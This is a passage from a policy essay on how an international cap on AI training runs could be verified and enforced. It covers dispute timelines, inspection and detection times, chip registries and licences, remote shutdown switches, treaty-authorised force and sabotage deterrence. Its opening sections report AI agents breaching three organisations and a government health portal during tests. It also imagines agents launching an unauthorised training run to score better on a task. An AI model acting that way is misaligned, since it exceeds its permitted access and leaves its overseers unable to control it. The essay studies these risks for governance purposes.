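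On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only after a delay.

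The Australian case comes closest to a dispute between states, because the system belonged to a foreign government. Under the Commission's rules, the agent's act would not count as an act of the United States, since no American official is known to have ordered or controlled it. Australia could still argue that the United States had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. That argument would be weak for the first such incident, because few governments had prepared for one, but it would grow stronger with each later incident.

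None of these incidents broke an arms control agreement, but a breach of the cap could come to light in the same way. The OpenAI agents did their damage in three days, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest one. If a company took that long to notice a breach, a three-month training run would already be finished, and its government would find out even later.

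### A breach nobody intended

If AI agents with access to a company's chips started a large training run on their own initiative, perhaps to score better on a task, the law would probably treat them as the company's tools, since it recognises only people and organisations as actors. The company would be responsible under national law for failing to control them, much as it would be for a faulty machine.

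Whether the government had broken the treaty would depend on how the parties had worded the cap. International law does not generally require intent, so a state can break a treaty by accident if the treaty simply forbids a result. The accident would be a breach if the parties had guaranteed that no training run on their territory would exceed the cap, but it might not be if they had only promised to take reasonable steps.

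A strict guarantee gives governments a strong reason to supervise their companies, but it also gives them a reason to hide accidents. One answer is to punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself. A government that reported an unplanned run within a few days, stopped it and let inspectors see the records might only have to ensure the model was deleted, while one that stayed silent for three months would face the full penalty.

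It would still be hard to tell accidents from excuses, because a government could order a run and then blame rogue agents when inspectors found it. Investigators used the Hugging Face agents' records to work out what the agents had been trying to do, so the treaty would need to require companies to keep such records and hand them over.

### Smuggled chips

The closest AI equivalents to Khan's traders are the people who move restricted chips to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of misleading the suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, about where the servers would end up. That December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. The same day, Trump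 allowed H200 sales to China.

As in Khan's case, the goods passed through legitimate companies and third countries with false statements about the final user. But the smugglers broke American export rules that China had never accepted, so Beijing had no duty to stop them. Under the reference agreement, both governments would have to declare their large stocks of chips. Smuggled chips would then be undeclared, and China would have to look for them. An American prosecutor would still need witnesses and invoices from Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong, the kind of help Germany asked for and didn't get in the Lerch case.

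### Would the rules bind only American companies?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI treaty would bind only the American side, because courts would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They think Beijing wants such a treaty because it intends to cheat and because slowing the leading country would help China. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union, and China's conduct under trade agreements as precedents. The institute that published their article also published the study by Koch and colleagues.

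The concern that American companies would be held to the rules more strictly than Chinese ones is partly justified. An American company that broke the law would have to worry about prosecutors, journalists, shareholders and its own staff, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a training run that the Party wanted would risk prison. A state can also hide forbidden work inside a civilian organisation for many years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme at Biopreparat.

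Chinese companies do obey Chinese law when the government is serious about enforcing it. Before new rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their custom agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. The main difference from the United States is that Chinese law does little to restrain the Party itself. A Chinese company is therefore less likely than an American one to break the cap without its government's approval, and a breach would more often be an act of the state. That case is legally simpler, but proving that the state ordered the breach would be very difficult.

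American law doesn't apply treaties as faithfully as Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress could write similar exceptions into an AI law, and Chinese officials could cite them as proof that the treaty bound only China.

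Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips than negotiate. To show how badly governments police export controls, they describe the Singapore case and report that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of the section containing these examples.) If violations by private companies make a treaty hopeless, they weaken export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that poorly enforced export controls still slow China without restricting the United States, whereas a poorly enforced treaty would slow only the side that obeys it. That reply is strong if China can hide a large training run from inspectors, but much weaker if inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, because the treaty would then rely less on Chinese courts.

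### What private developers add

Private developers also make some violations harder to hide. Khan got his parts from companies in dozens of countries, but only a few companies in the two countries can train a model near the cap. These few companies publish accounts or answer to investors, and they announce many of their large data centres.

AI companies also employ people who can quit and speak publicly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. The next month, recently departed employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Coxon and these employees were giving opinions about danger, which is easier than disclosing a secret violation. Still, they could speak at home and under their own names,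 whereas the scientists who exposed the Soviet and Taiwanese programmes had to flee abroad first.

Outside auditors could give a foreign government better evidence than rumour. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays can lose the work if it finds too many problems, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American auditor. The parties could approve a joint list of auditors and assign them to companies at random.

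### Laws already on the books

An AI treaty would need its own version of Article VII, and some of the domestic rules it could build on already exist. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law's definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so it might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject.

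The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model sold in Europe, wherever its developer is based. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risks, must assess those risks and report serious incidents. The law would cover a Chinese company that sells its models in Europe, but not a model built only for the Chinese or American armed forces.

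The penalties differ widely between California and the EU. The training run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. California's largest fine, $1 million per violation, would add less than 1% to that cost. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, more than four times the cost of the run. But neither law limits the size of a training run, so a company that reported properly could train as large a model as it liked.

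The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it. A government required to forbid training runs above a cap could not rely on a voluntary accord. It would need a law that made such runs an offence, covered companies' data centres abroad, and set a fine larger than the value of the model.

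## Could a dispute over AI be settled before it stopped mattering?

A Swiss court sentenced the Tinner family about nine years after the seizure of the *BBC China*. Disputes between governments over alleged breaches of agreements have not ended much faster. The five below lasted four to fourteen years, from the first sign of a violation to a settlement, a penalty or the violator's success.

| Dispute | First sign | Formal accusation or finding | Outcome | Length |
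|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984 | Soviet admission, October 1989 | 6 years 3 months |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008 | July 2014 | End of the INF Treaty, August 2019 | About 11 years |
| Iran's enrichment | August 2002 | September 2005 | Nuclear deal, July 2015 | 12 years 11 months |
| North Korea's plutonium | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | First nuclear test, October 2006 | About 14 years |
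| Syria's attacks on Ltamenah | March 2017 | April 2020 | Loss of its OPCW vote, April 2021 | 4 years 1 month |

The length of each dispute depends on when one starts and stops counting. The Iranian dispute reopened in 2018, and the Syrian one would be nearly eight years long if it started with the Ghouta attack. North Korea's would be just over two years long if it ended with the 1994 freeze.

The five disputes lasted about 49 years in total. Gathering and judging the evidence took about 13 of those years, and the other 35 or so came after a formal accusation or finding. Even if the North Korean dispute is counted only up to the freeze, more than 60% of the time came after the accusation or finding.

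Analysis took longest in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, partly because each test could pass as legal by itself. American officials also waited more than two years after briefing Congress before they publicly accused Russia. Consultation then added little except delay, since the treaty's commission met only twice in the next five years. In the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and Iran, diplomacy took most of the time, as governments exchanged offers for years.

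Votes themselves took little time, but a failed vote could delay a case for years. After Russian vetoes ended the first investigation in Syria, the OPCW had to create a new team, which reported more than two years later. The OPCW then gave Syria 90 days to put matters right, and its members voted the following spring.

Better sensors and faster laboratories would therefore have shortened only about a quarter of the time these disputes took. The delay did little harm at Krasnoyarsk because the radar was unfinished. The Iranian deal also came before Iran had a bomb, and American officials said it would keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for one, up from two or three months. North Korea got its weapon before any settlement.

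### One month, three months, one year

Nuclear inspectors have long planned their work around how quickly a state could turn its material into a bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long it would take to convert different materials into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds of either would take one to three weeks. If the material is still inside used reactor fuel, the state must separate it first, so the whole process would take one to three months. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment and would take three to twelve months.

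These estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and made all the other parts of the bomb, and they leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary stated the principle that the time between diversion and detection should roughly match the conversion time. It gave three goals for countries where the agency had not ruled out secret nuclear work:

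- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in used fuel
- one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

These goals determined how often inspectors visited. The 2022 edition describes targets that the agency sets for each country.

Even the one-month goal was too slow for the most dangerous material, because a state could turn stolen metal into bomb parts in 10 days. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes the further criticism that modern plants enrich uranium much faster than plants did when the IAEA set its goals. The agency has responded with some short-notice inspections of enrichment plants.

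The goals also cover only detection. No glossary limits how long governments take to respond.

### How long does a forbidden run take?

Belfield compares an AI training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, because each is the step that outsiders can monitor and control. The length of the run is then the nearest equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time. It equals the number of operations in the run divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the developer achieves.

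Ten thousand of the H100 chips from the earlier example, each running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations would take them 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about three days.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
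| 10^25 operations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

The 40% is an assumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses 50% in its cost estimates. Using that figure here would cut 29 days to 23. Newer chips would shorten every duration in the table.

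A violator without a working cluster would need longer. One with chips but no building might need four more months, the fastest construction time Finke cites. One with no chips and no chip industry could need ten years or more, according to Scher and colleagues. They propose leaving existing chips in place under monitoring, but admit that this might make breakout too fast to stop. An inspectorate that copied the IAEA's approach would therefore want to detect misuse of a large running cluster within days, but could take a few months to notice a missing stockpile of chips.

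Monthly visits would rarely catch a training run in progress on the largest clusters. If a run lasts three days and an inspector arrives at a random moment once every 30 days, the chance of finding it in progress is about 10%. Inspectors could still discover it later from the cluster's records, but by then the model would exist. In their Uppsala inspection study, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backstop. In their treaty data, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments sent to each other's territory.

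Scher and colleagues also try to speed up what happens after detection. Under their draft treaty, a government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the draft treaty's executive council called for a challenge inspection, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours.

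Inspectors could then reach a suspect site about a week after the complaint, if the council acted at once. That is soon enough to interrupt a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, but not one of 10^25 operations. However, the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would need consensus to order an inspection, so an accused member could block one by withholding its vote.

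### What a year of delay would cost

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. The measure is the length of the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the recent pace at "roughly every four months".

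If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold during a one-year dispute. It would grow 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days. Each of the five disputes in the first table lasted at least four years.

These figures need several caveats. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to use without supervision. In March 2026 METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, and in May it said its current tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how fast people think AI is improving. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into military power or danger.

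Extending these trends over a five-year dispute would not produce useful numbers. If the best model could do a 16-hour job when the dispute started, by the end it could do a job of about three working years at seven months per doubling, or about 260 working years at four months per doubling. Both rates fit some of the data, and nobody has tasks long enough to check either result.

The trend could also slow if chips, electricity or money run short, or accelerate if AI systems speed up AI research. A cap on training would itself change the rate, and all these measurements come from years without one.

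### The time left to respond

A dispute can also become harder to settle while nobody is cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled an agreement between two countries to pause AI development entirely. The leader starts six months ahead, and Gan examined how long it would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed work.

The follower would need more than six months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If copying at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research and closes 13% of the remaining gap each month, then at constant speeds catching up takes ln(1 + 3.9) / 0.13, or about 12 months.

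Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, however. Gan assumes that the stock of computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If the follower started cheating one year into the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it started two years in, it would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country's AI had improved.

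Gan then asks how long the pause would be worth maintaining. In his example each country values the pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If cheating is detected in time, the result is an open race. Cheating therefore stops being better than keeping the pause once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5. But detection has to come sooner as the catch-up time shrinks, so monitoring gets more expensive. After 18.9 months the monitoring needed would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

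That date assumes the honest country resumes work the moment it detects cheating. If restarting takes a month, the agreement lasts 14.8 months, and if it takes two, 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. In Syria's case, a year passed between the investigators' finding and the vote to impose a penalty, even though the penalty was only the loss of Syria's voting rights.

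Gan chose these values for illustration, not to predict how long a real treaty would last. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8 of a planned three-year pause, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. In one version of his example, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. The reference AI agreement would also allow training runs below a cap, so both sides would keep making progress, which Gan's pause excludes.

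### When speed helps

Faster progress could make some penalties work better. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of chips and a coalition stops supplying one of them. If the other country's stock doubles every six months, the rate Gan assumes for total computing power, the sanctioned country will have a quarter as much after one year and a sixteenth after two. If the stock doubled only every two years, the sanctioned country would have about 70% as much after one year.

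A coalition might therefore not have to hold for long. The four-government coalition in the earlier example had a 36% chance of lasting five years, but it would have an 81% chance of lasting one. Iraq's sanctions had to last until Saddam Hussein gave up hope of outlasting them, but a country falling behind in AI by a factor of four each year would feel the loss much sooner.

This helps only against a violator that mainly wants to lead. Better training methods would let a sanctioned country keep improving with the chips it had, so it could still reach a dangerous ability while falling behind other countries. The violator could also have finished its forbidden model before the coalition met.

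Technical evidence might arrive faster too. Records from a data centre could show an undeclared run within hours, while investigators needed three years to say who had bombed Ltamenah. But the verification tools would have to be ready before the dispute. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but might be able to after a few years of serious work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing and installing such tools takes substantial time, which governments may not have if they wait for a catastrophe before starting.

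Baker's nuclear history supports starting early. All the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors before it covered every declared nuclear facility in a country.

### When the rule expires first

Better training methods would also shrink the advantage from a single violation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a competitor could legally match a model trained with twice the permitted computing in under eight months, and one trained with ten times the permitted computing in about two years.

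A minor breach could thus stop mattering before the first formal meeting about it. An accused government would know this, and could stall by politely answering every question until then. But if it kept breaking the cap, it would also apply the better methods to its larger runs and keep its lead. Even a single forbidden model could do lasting harm in eight months, for instance by finding weaknesses in the other country's computer networks.

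The rules would also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted in 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed. They think AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. A five-year dispute would span two to ten such cycles, and by the end the disputed records might no longer reflect how developers trained their models.

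Change can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such advance would come with little warning, whereas steady improvement would let the parties plan when to lower the cap.

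The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China could each veto it. If either country were already accused of exceeding the old threshold, it would have an obvious reason to veto a lower one, which could make its next training run a violation too.

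## What could enforce an AI agreement besides sanctions and withdrawal?

Researchers have written much more about how to catch a government breaking an AI agreement than about how to stop it. Baker and colleagues say they do not cover enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) does not address which responses would be proportionate to a violation, leaving that to future work. Wasil and colleagues also set enforcement aside, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

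Yet most of the delay in the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and Iran came after the accusation, in the part that this research leaves out.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, four include a switch that disables chips, and three include chip licences that expire. The paper assesses only whether such measures are technically feasible, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections to them. The United States and China have agreed to none of the measures.

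### Penalties written in advance

The simplest tool is a list of penalties that the parties write into the agreement before either has cheated, and before a trade deal or summit gives anyone a reason to be lenient. Snapback, which brought UN sanctions back on Iran, was a penalty agreed in advance in this way. A list needs no new technology, so the parties could adopt one as soon as they agreed on its contents.

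Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the executive council to respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the violator give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending the forceful measures in Article XII. But the treaty does not specify which response should follow which violation. The council must also reach consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

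The parties to the reference AI agreement could set more specific penalties. The owner of an undeclared cluster might lose the chips in it, and a country whose run exceeded the cap might have its cap lowered for two years. The violator would still have to cooperate in its own punishment, unless it had already handed over something of value. Scher and colleagues mention one way to do this but leave it out of their draft. Each party would move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if that party withdrew.

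The infrastructure would in effect be a deposit. Suppose that cheating gains a government 10 units, as in the first section's example, that its deposit is worth 15, and that the chance of detection is 90%. If the host country confiscates the deposit after 80% of detected violations, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 15 = 10.8, just enough to outweigh the gain. If it does so after only 60%, the expected loss is 8.1, and the government still benefits from cheating. Either superpower could pressure the host, and few governments would send their best data centres abroad.

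Fixed penalties would make it harder for a government to soften its response for the sake of other goals. But someone must still decide whether a violation has occurred, and an American president who knew that finding one would automatically start a dispute with Beijing might interpret the evidence as generously as Reagan's officials did with Pakistan.

### Alarms instead of accusations

A mismatch in a data centre's records could trigger the automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. For example, the inspectorate would visit a site that drew far more power than its declared work required.

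Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can pass its own analysis to the executive council, which can propose an inspection even if no country has asked for one. But the consensus rule still applies, and inspectors need the approval of the country they are visiting. They can make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

Another article is closer to an automatic trigger. If the technical body decides that it can't be sure what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off until the body is sure. Doubt therefore counts against the owner, as Iraq's doubtful records counted against Iraq, but in that case the Security Council had to keep arguing about what to do. The weakness is again that the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions.

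False alarms would also be a problem. If inspectors checked 50 large sites every week and 1% of the checks wrongly signaled a mismatch, there would be 50 × 52 × 0.01 = 26 false alarms a year. If each led to a challenge inspection, they would use up 26 of the 40 that the draft allows in the two countries together. At a 2% error rate there would be 52, which is over the limit. If each of those 52 instead shut a site for a week, the average site would lose about one week a year. Requesting records after a first alarm, and sending inspectors only if the records did not explain it, would use fewer inspections and cause less disruption.

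Automatic alarms would remove the political risk of making an accusation, but they would not help with chips that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

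Governments could find more than a research institute can. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. A site of that size would need more than nine months for a run at the example cap of 10^26 operations, so detection is probably good enough for a cap at that level, as long as nobody splits the run between sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing.

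### Chips for members only

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries certified by an international agency could import advanced chips. The agreement would be built in four phases. Governments would first give every advanced chip a unique identifier and keep a registry of who owns it. They would then track chips as they change hands and audit random samples. In the third phase they would add security features to the chips themselves, and in the fourth they would tie imports to the agency's checks.

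Governments could build on existing export licensing, but they would have to create the agency. Belfield thinks building his proposed institutions could take years or decades.

Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar rule. Members may normally sell chips to one another, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines. Even a sale between members would need the consensus of the executive council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. A factory can turn out chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful. The council could also limit annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

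This tool would make it harder for a patron to protect a violator. A great power that kept supplying a banned client would itself be breaking the agreement, and the violation might show up in the registry. Members should also tire of the tool less than they do of ordinary sanctions, because they keep receiving something for taking part. But it works best on countries that import chips, so neither party to the reference agreement could be sure of stopping the other by refusing to sell.

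Governments also use chip sales as a bargaining tool, as Trump did when he allowed H200 sales to China. Under a treaty, selling chips to an uncertified country would be a violation, which would make such a deal more awkward. A government that badly wanted the sale could still press the agency to certify the buyer.

### Chips that need permission

A chip can also enforce a limit itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that is a cryptographic key unlocking a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another licence. This is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, so that the issuer could halt large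 training runs after the chips had been sold.

The idea began as a way to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a basic version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the chip's built-in software, or firmware. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they already had certain common security features.

A version that could hold up against a capable state with much to lose if caught would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security of two to five years. A year later, they knew of no significant progress.

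In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest a treaty version in which several countries would have to approve each chip licence. If one country left, the others could stop approving its licences, and its chips would stop working. They also suggest a blunter option, a pair of switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Their draft requires neither. It lists remote deactivation as a possible way to monitor chips, but only the executive council could use it, which means the United States and China acting together.

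Expiring licences would make the penalty the default, because the chips would stop working unless the other parties kept approving them. Nobody would need to pass a resolution, search lorries or hold a coalition together. In the earlier example of three bodies, each 60% likely to act, removing the need for the last one to act would raise the punishment rate from under 22% to 36%. The expected penalty would then be 0.9 × 0.36 × 40 ≈ 13, which is more than the gain of 10.

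The length of the licence matters because a violator could keep computing until its last licence ran out. In one week, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at the efficiency assumed earlier, roughly a quarter of the example cap. A million would perform 2.4 × 10^26, more than twice the cap, so their licences would have to last less than three days to keep them under it. But then a three-day failure at the office that issued the licences would stop a million chips, along with any hospitals and banks that relied on them.

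Licences would deal with coalitions that tire of enforcing penalties, and with patrons that vote for penalties and then don't apply them. They would not improve doubtful evidence, and they would make mistakes more harmful. The United States took months to go to war over its mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons, and inspectors were still working during that time. A mistaken refusal to renew a licence would take effect within days.

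### Who would hold the keys?

Sceptics doubt that any major power would let a rival switch off its infrastructure. Baker and colleagues also warn that chips with a built-in enforcement function carry a risk of adversarial use. A government could refuse licences to a rival to win a trade dispute, or at the start of a war.

China has already shown how it might react to chips that could be tracked or disabled remotely. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 chip contained a hidden means of doing either. American legislators had recently proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied the claims and argued publicly that no chip should have a kill switch. Washington would probably be at least as worried about a Chinese veto over data centres that served American hospitals or armed forces.

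A rule for sharing the keys can't fully solve this for two countries. If both must approve a renewal, either can shut down the other by refusing, and if both must agree to a shutdown, the violator can block it.

Neutral countries could hold keys too. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral states each held one key, and a country's chips kept running as long as any three holders approved. If one superpower accused the other of a violation, the accused would approve its own licences and the accuser would not, so the chips would stop if at least two of the three neutral states refused. If each independently had a 60% chance of refusing after a real violation, the chips would stop about 65% of the time. If the accusation were a pretext and each had only a 10% chance of refusing, they would stop about 3% of the time. This protects a government from abuse quite well, but the accuser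 has to persuade two other governments while both superpowers press them.

Supporters could reply that Washington and Moscow once accepted something comparable under the ABM Treaty, which kept each country open to the other's missiles. The comparison holds for a war but is weaker for everyday disputes, because no leader would fire a missile over tariffs, while refusing a licence would be easy and would kill no one. The other government could refuse licences in return, but that threat would discourage the first refusal only if both countries depended about equally on the licensed chips.

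Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement that might be easier to accept. Each country would license its own chips, using a known set of machines that the other country could monitor. The other country would see every licence, which would give it early warning, but it could not refuse one as a penalty.

Any version depends on sound hardware security. Baker and colleagues interviewed hardware specialists and found the history of such features "mixed at best". Companies have had commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and a hardware flaw usually can't be repaired once the chip has been made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The other parties might also go on trusting a weak lock after it had failed.

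### A treaty that permits force

Scher and colleagues go furthest in Article XII of their draft, on Protective Actions. Any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, may act to stop it. This applies to members, former members and countries that never joined. The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

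The draft says that, except in an emergency, a member should try restrictions on trade and assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and state the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Afterwards the executive council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

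The draft also makes a violation easier to establish, because any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The accuser doesn't have to prove what the developer intended, which avoids the weakness of Article I of the BWC. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, far below the example cap.

Because the draft lets one member act alone, neither a patron's veto nor a coalition's loss of will could block enforcement. A country could not escape by withdrawing, either. But the draft gives a great deal of power to the government that judges the evidence, and in 2003 the United States thought its evidence of Iraqi weapons was credible when it was wrong. The council could review a mistaken attack, but it could not condemn one by the United States or China without the attacker's consent.

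The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of the draft. A small country might have to accept a strike on a data centre, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be relied on to accept an attack because it had signed a treaty. The legal basis is also contested. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred. Many lawyers extend that right to imminent attacks, but few would extend it to a training run.

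Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents, but note that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it works. Inspectors lost access after each attack, which supports their caution. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no political will for their agreement exists yet.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Even without a treaty, governments could also threaten to wreck each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

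Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superpower could not tolerate a rival's attempt to build a vastly more powerful AI. The rival might lose control of the system, putting everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Each government would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeded, and if both expected this, neither would start one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents such a standoff as a possible default outcome. It describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks, to tampering with models, to destroying data centres or chip factories. For the standoff to be stable, each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. The precedents it cites include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War.

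In Iklé's terms, spoiling a single training run is restorative, since the violator loses the model but can try again. Destroying the site is punitive, since 100,000 chips are worth $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use. But punishment may also lead a government to hide its work, as when Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

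*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising but that relying on sabotage is dangerous. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, a rival could stop them only by threatening to fire missiles at a data centre, which risks nuclear war. AI companies already have good reasons to improve their security, such as preventing theft of their models, and each improvement would leave rivals with fewer options milder than a missile threat.

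A country could sabotage another's AI project without votes, allies or proof that would convince a third country, so neither a violator's patrons nor a coalition that had lost interest in enforcement could prevent it. But the attacker alone would have to judge doubtful evidence, and might act on a false alarm or miss a well-hidden project.

An agreement could give each government a clearer view of what the other was building, but the same information would help an attacker. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have to register the location, type and number of its large stocks of chips and update the list at least every 90 days. They favour concentrating chips in declared sites partly because the chips would then be easier to disable. A government that feared an attack would have a reason to leave its most valuable data centre, the site inspectors would most need to see, off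 the list.
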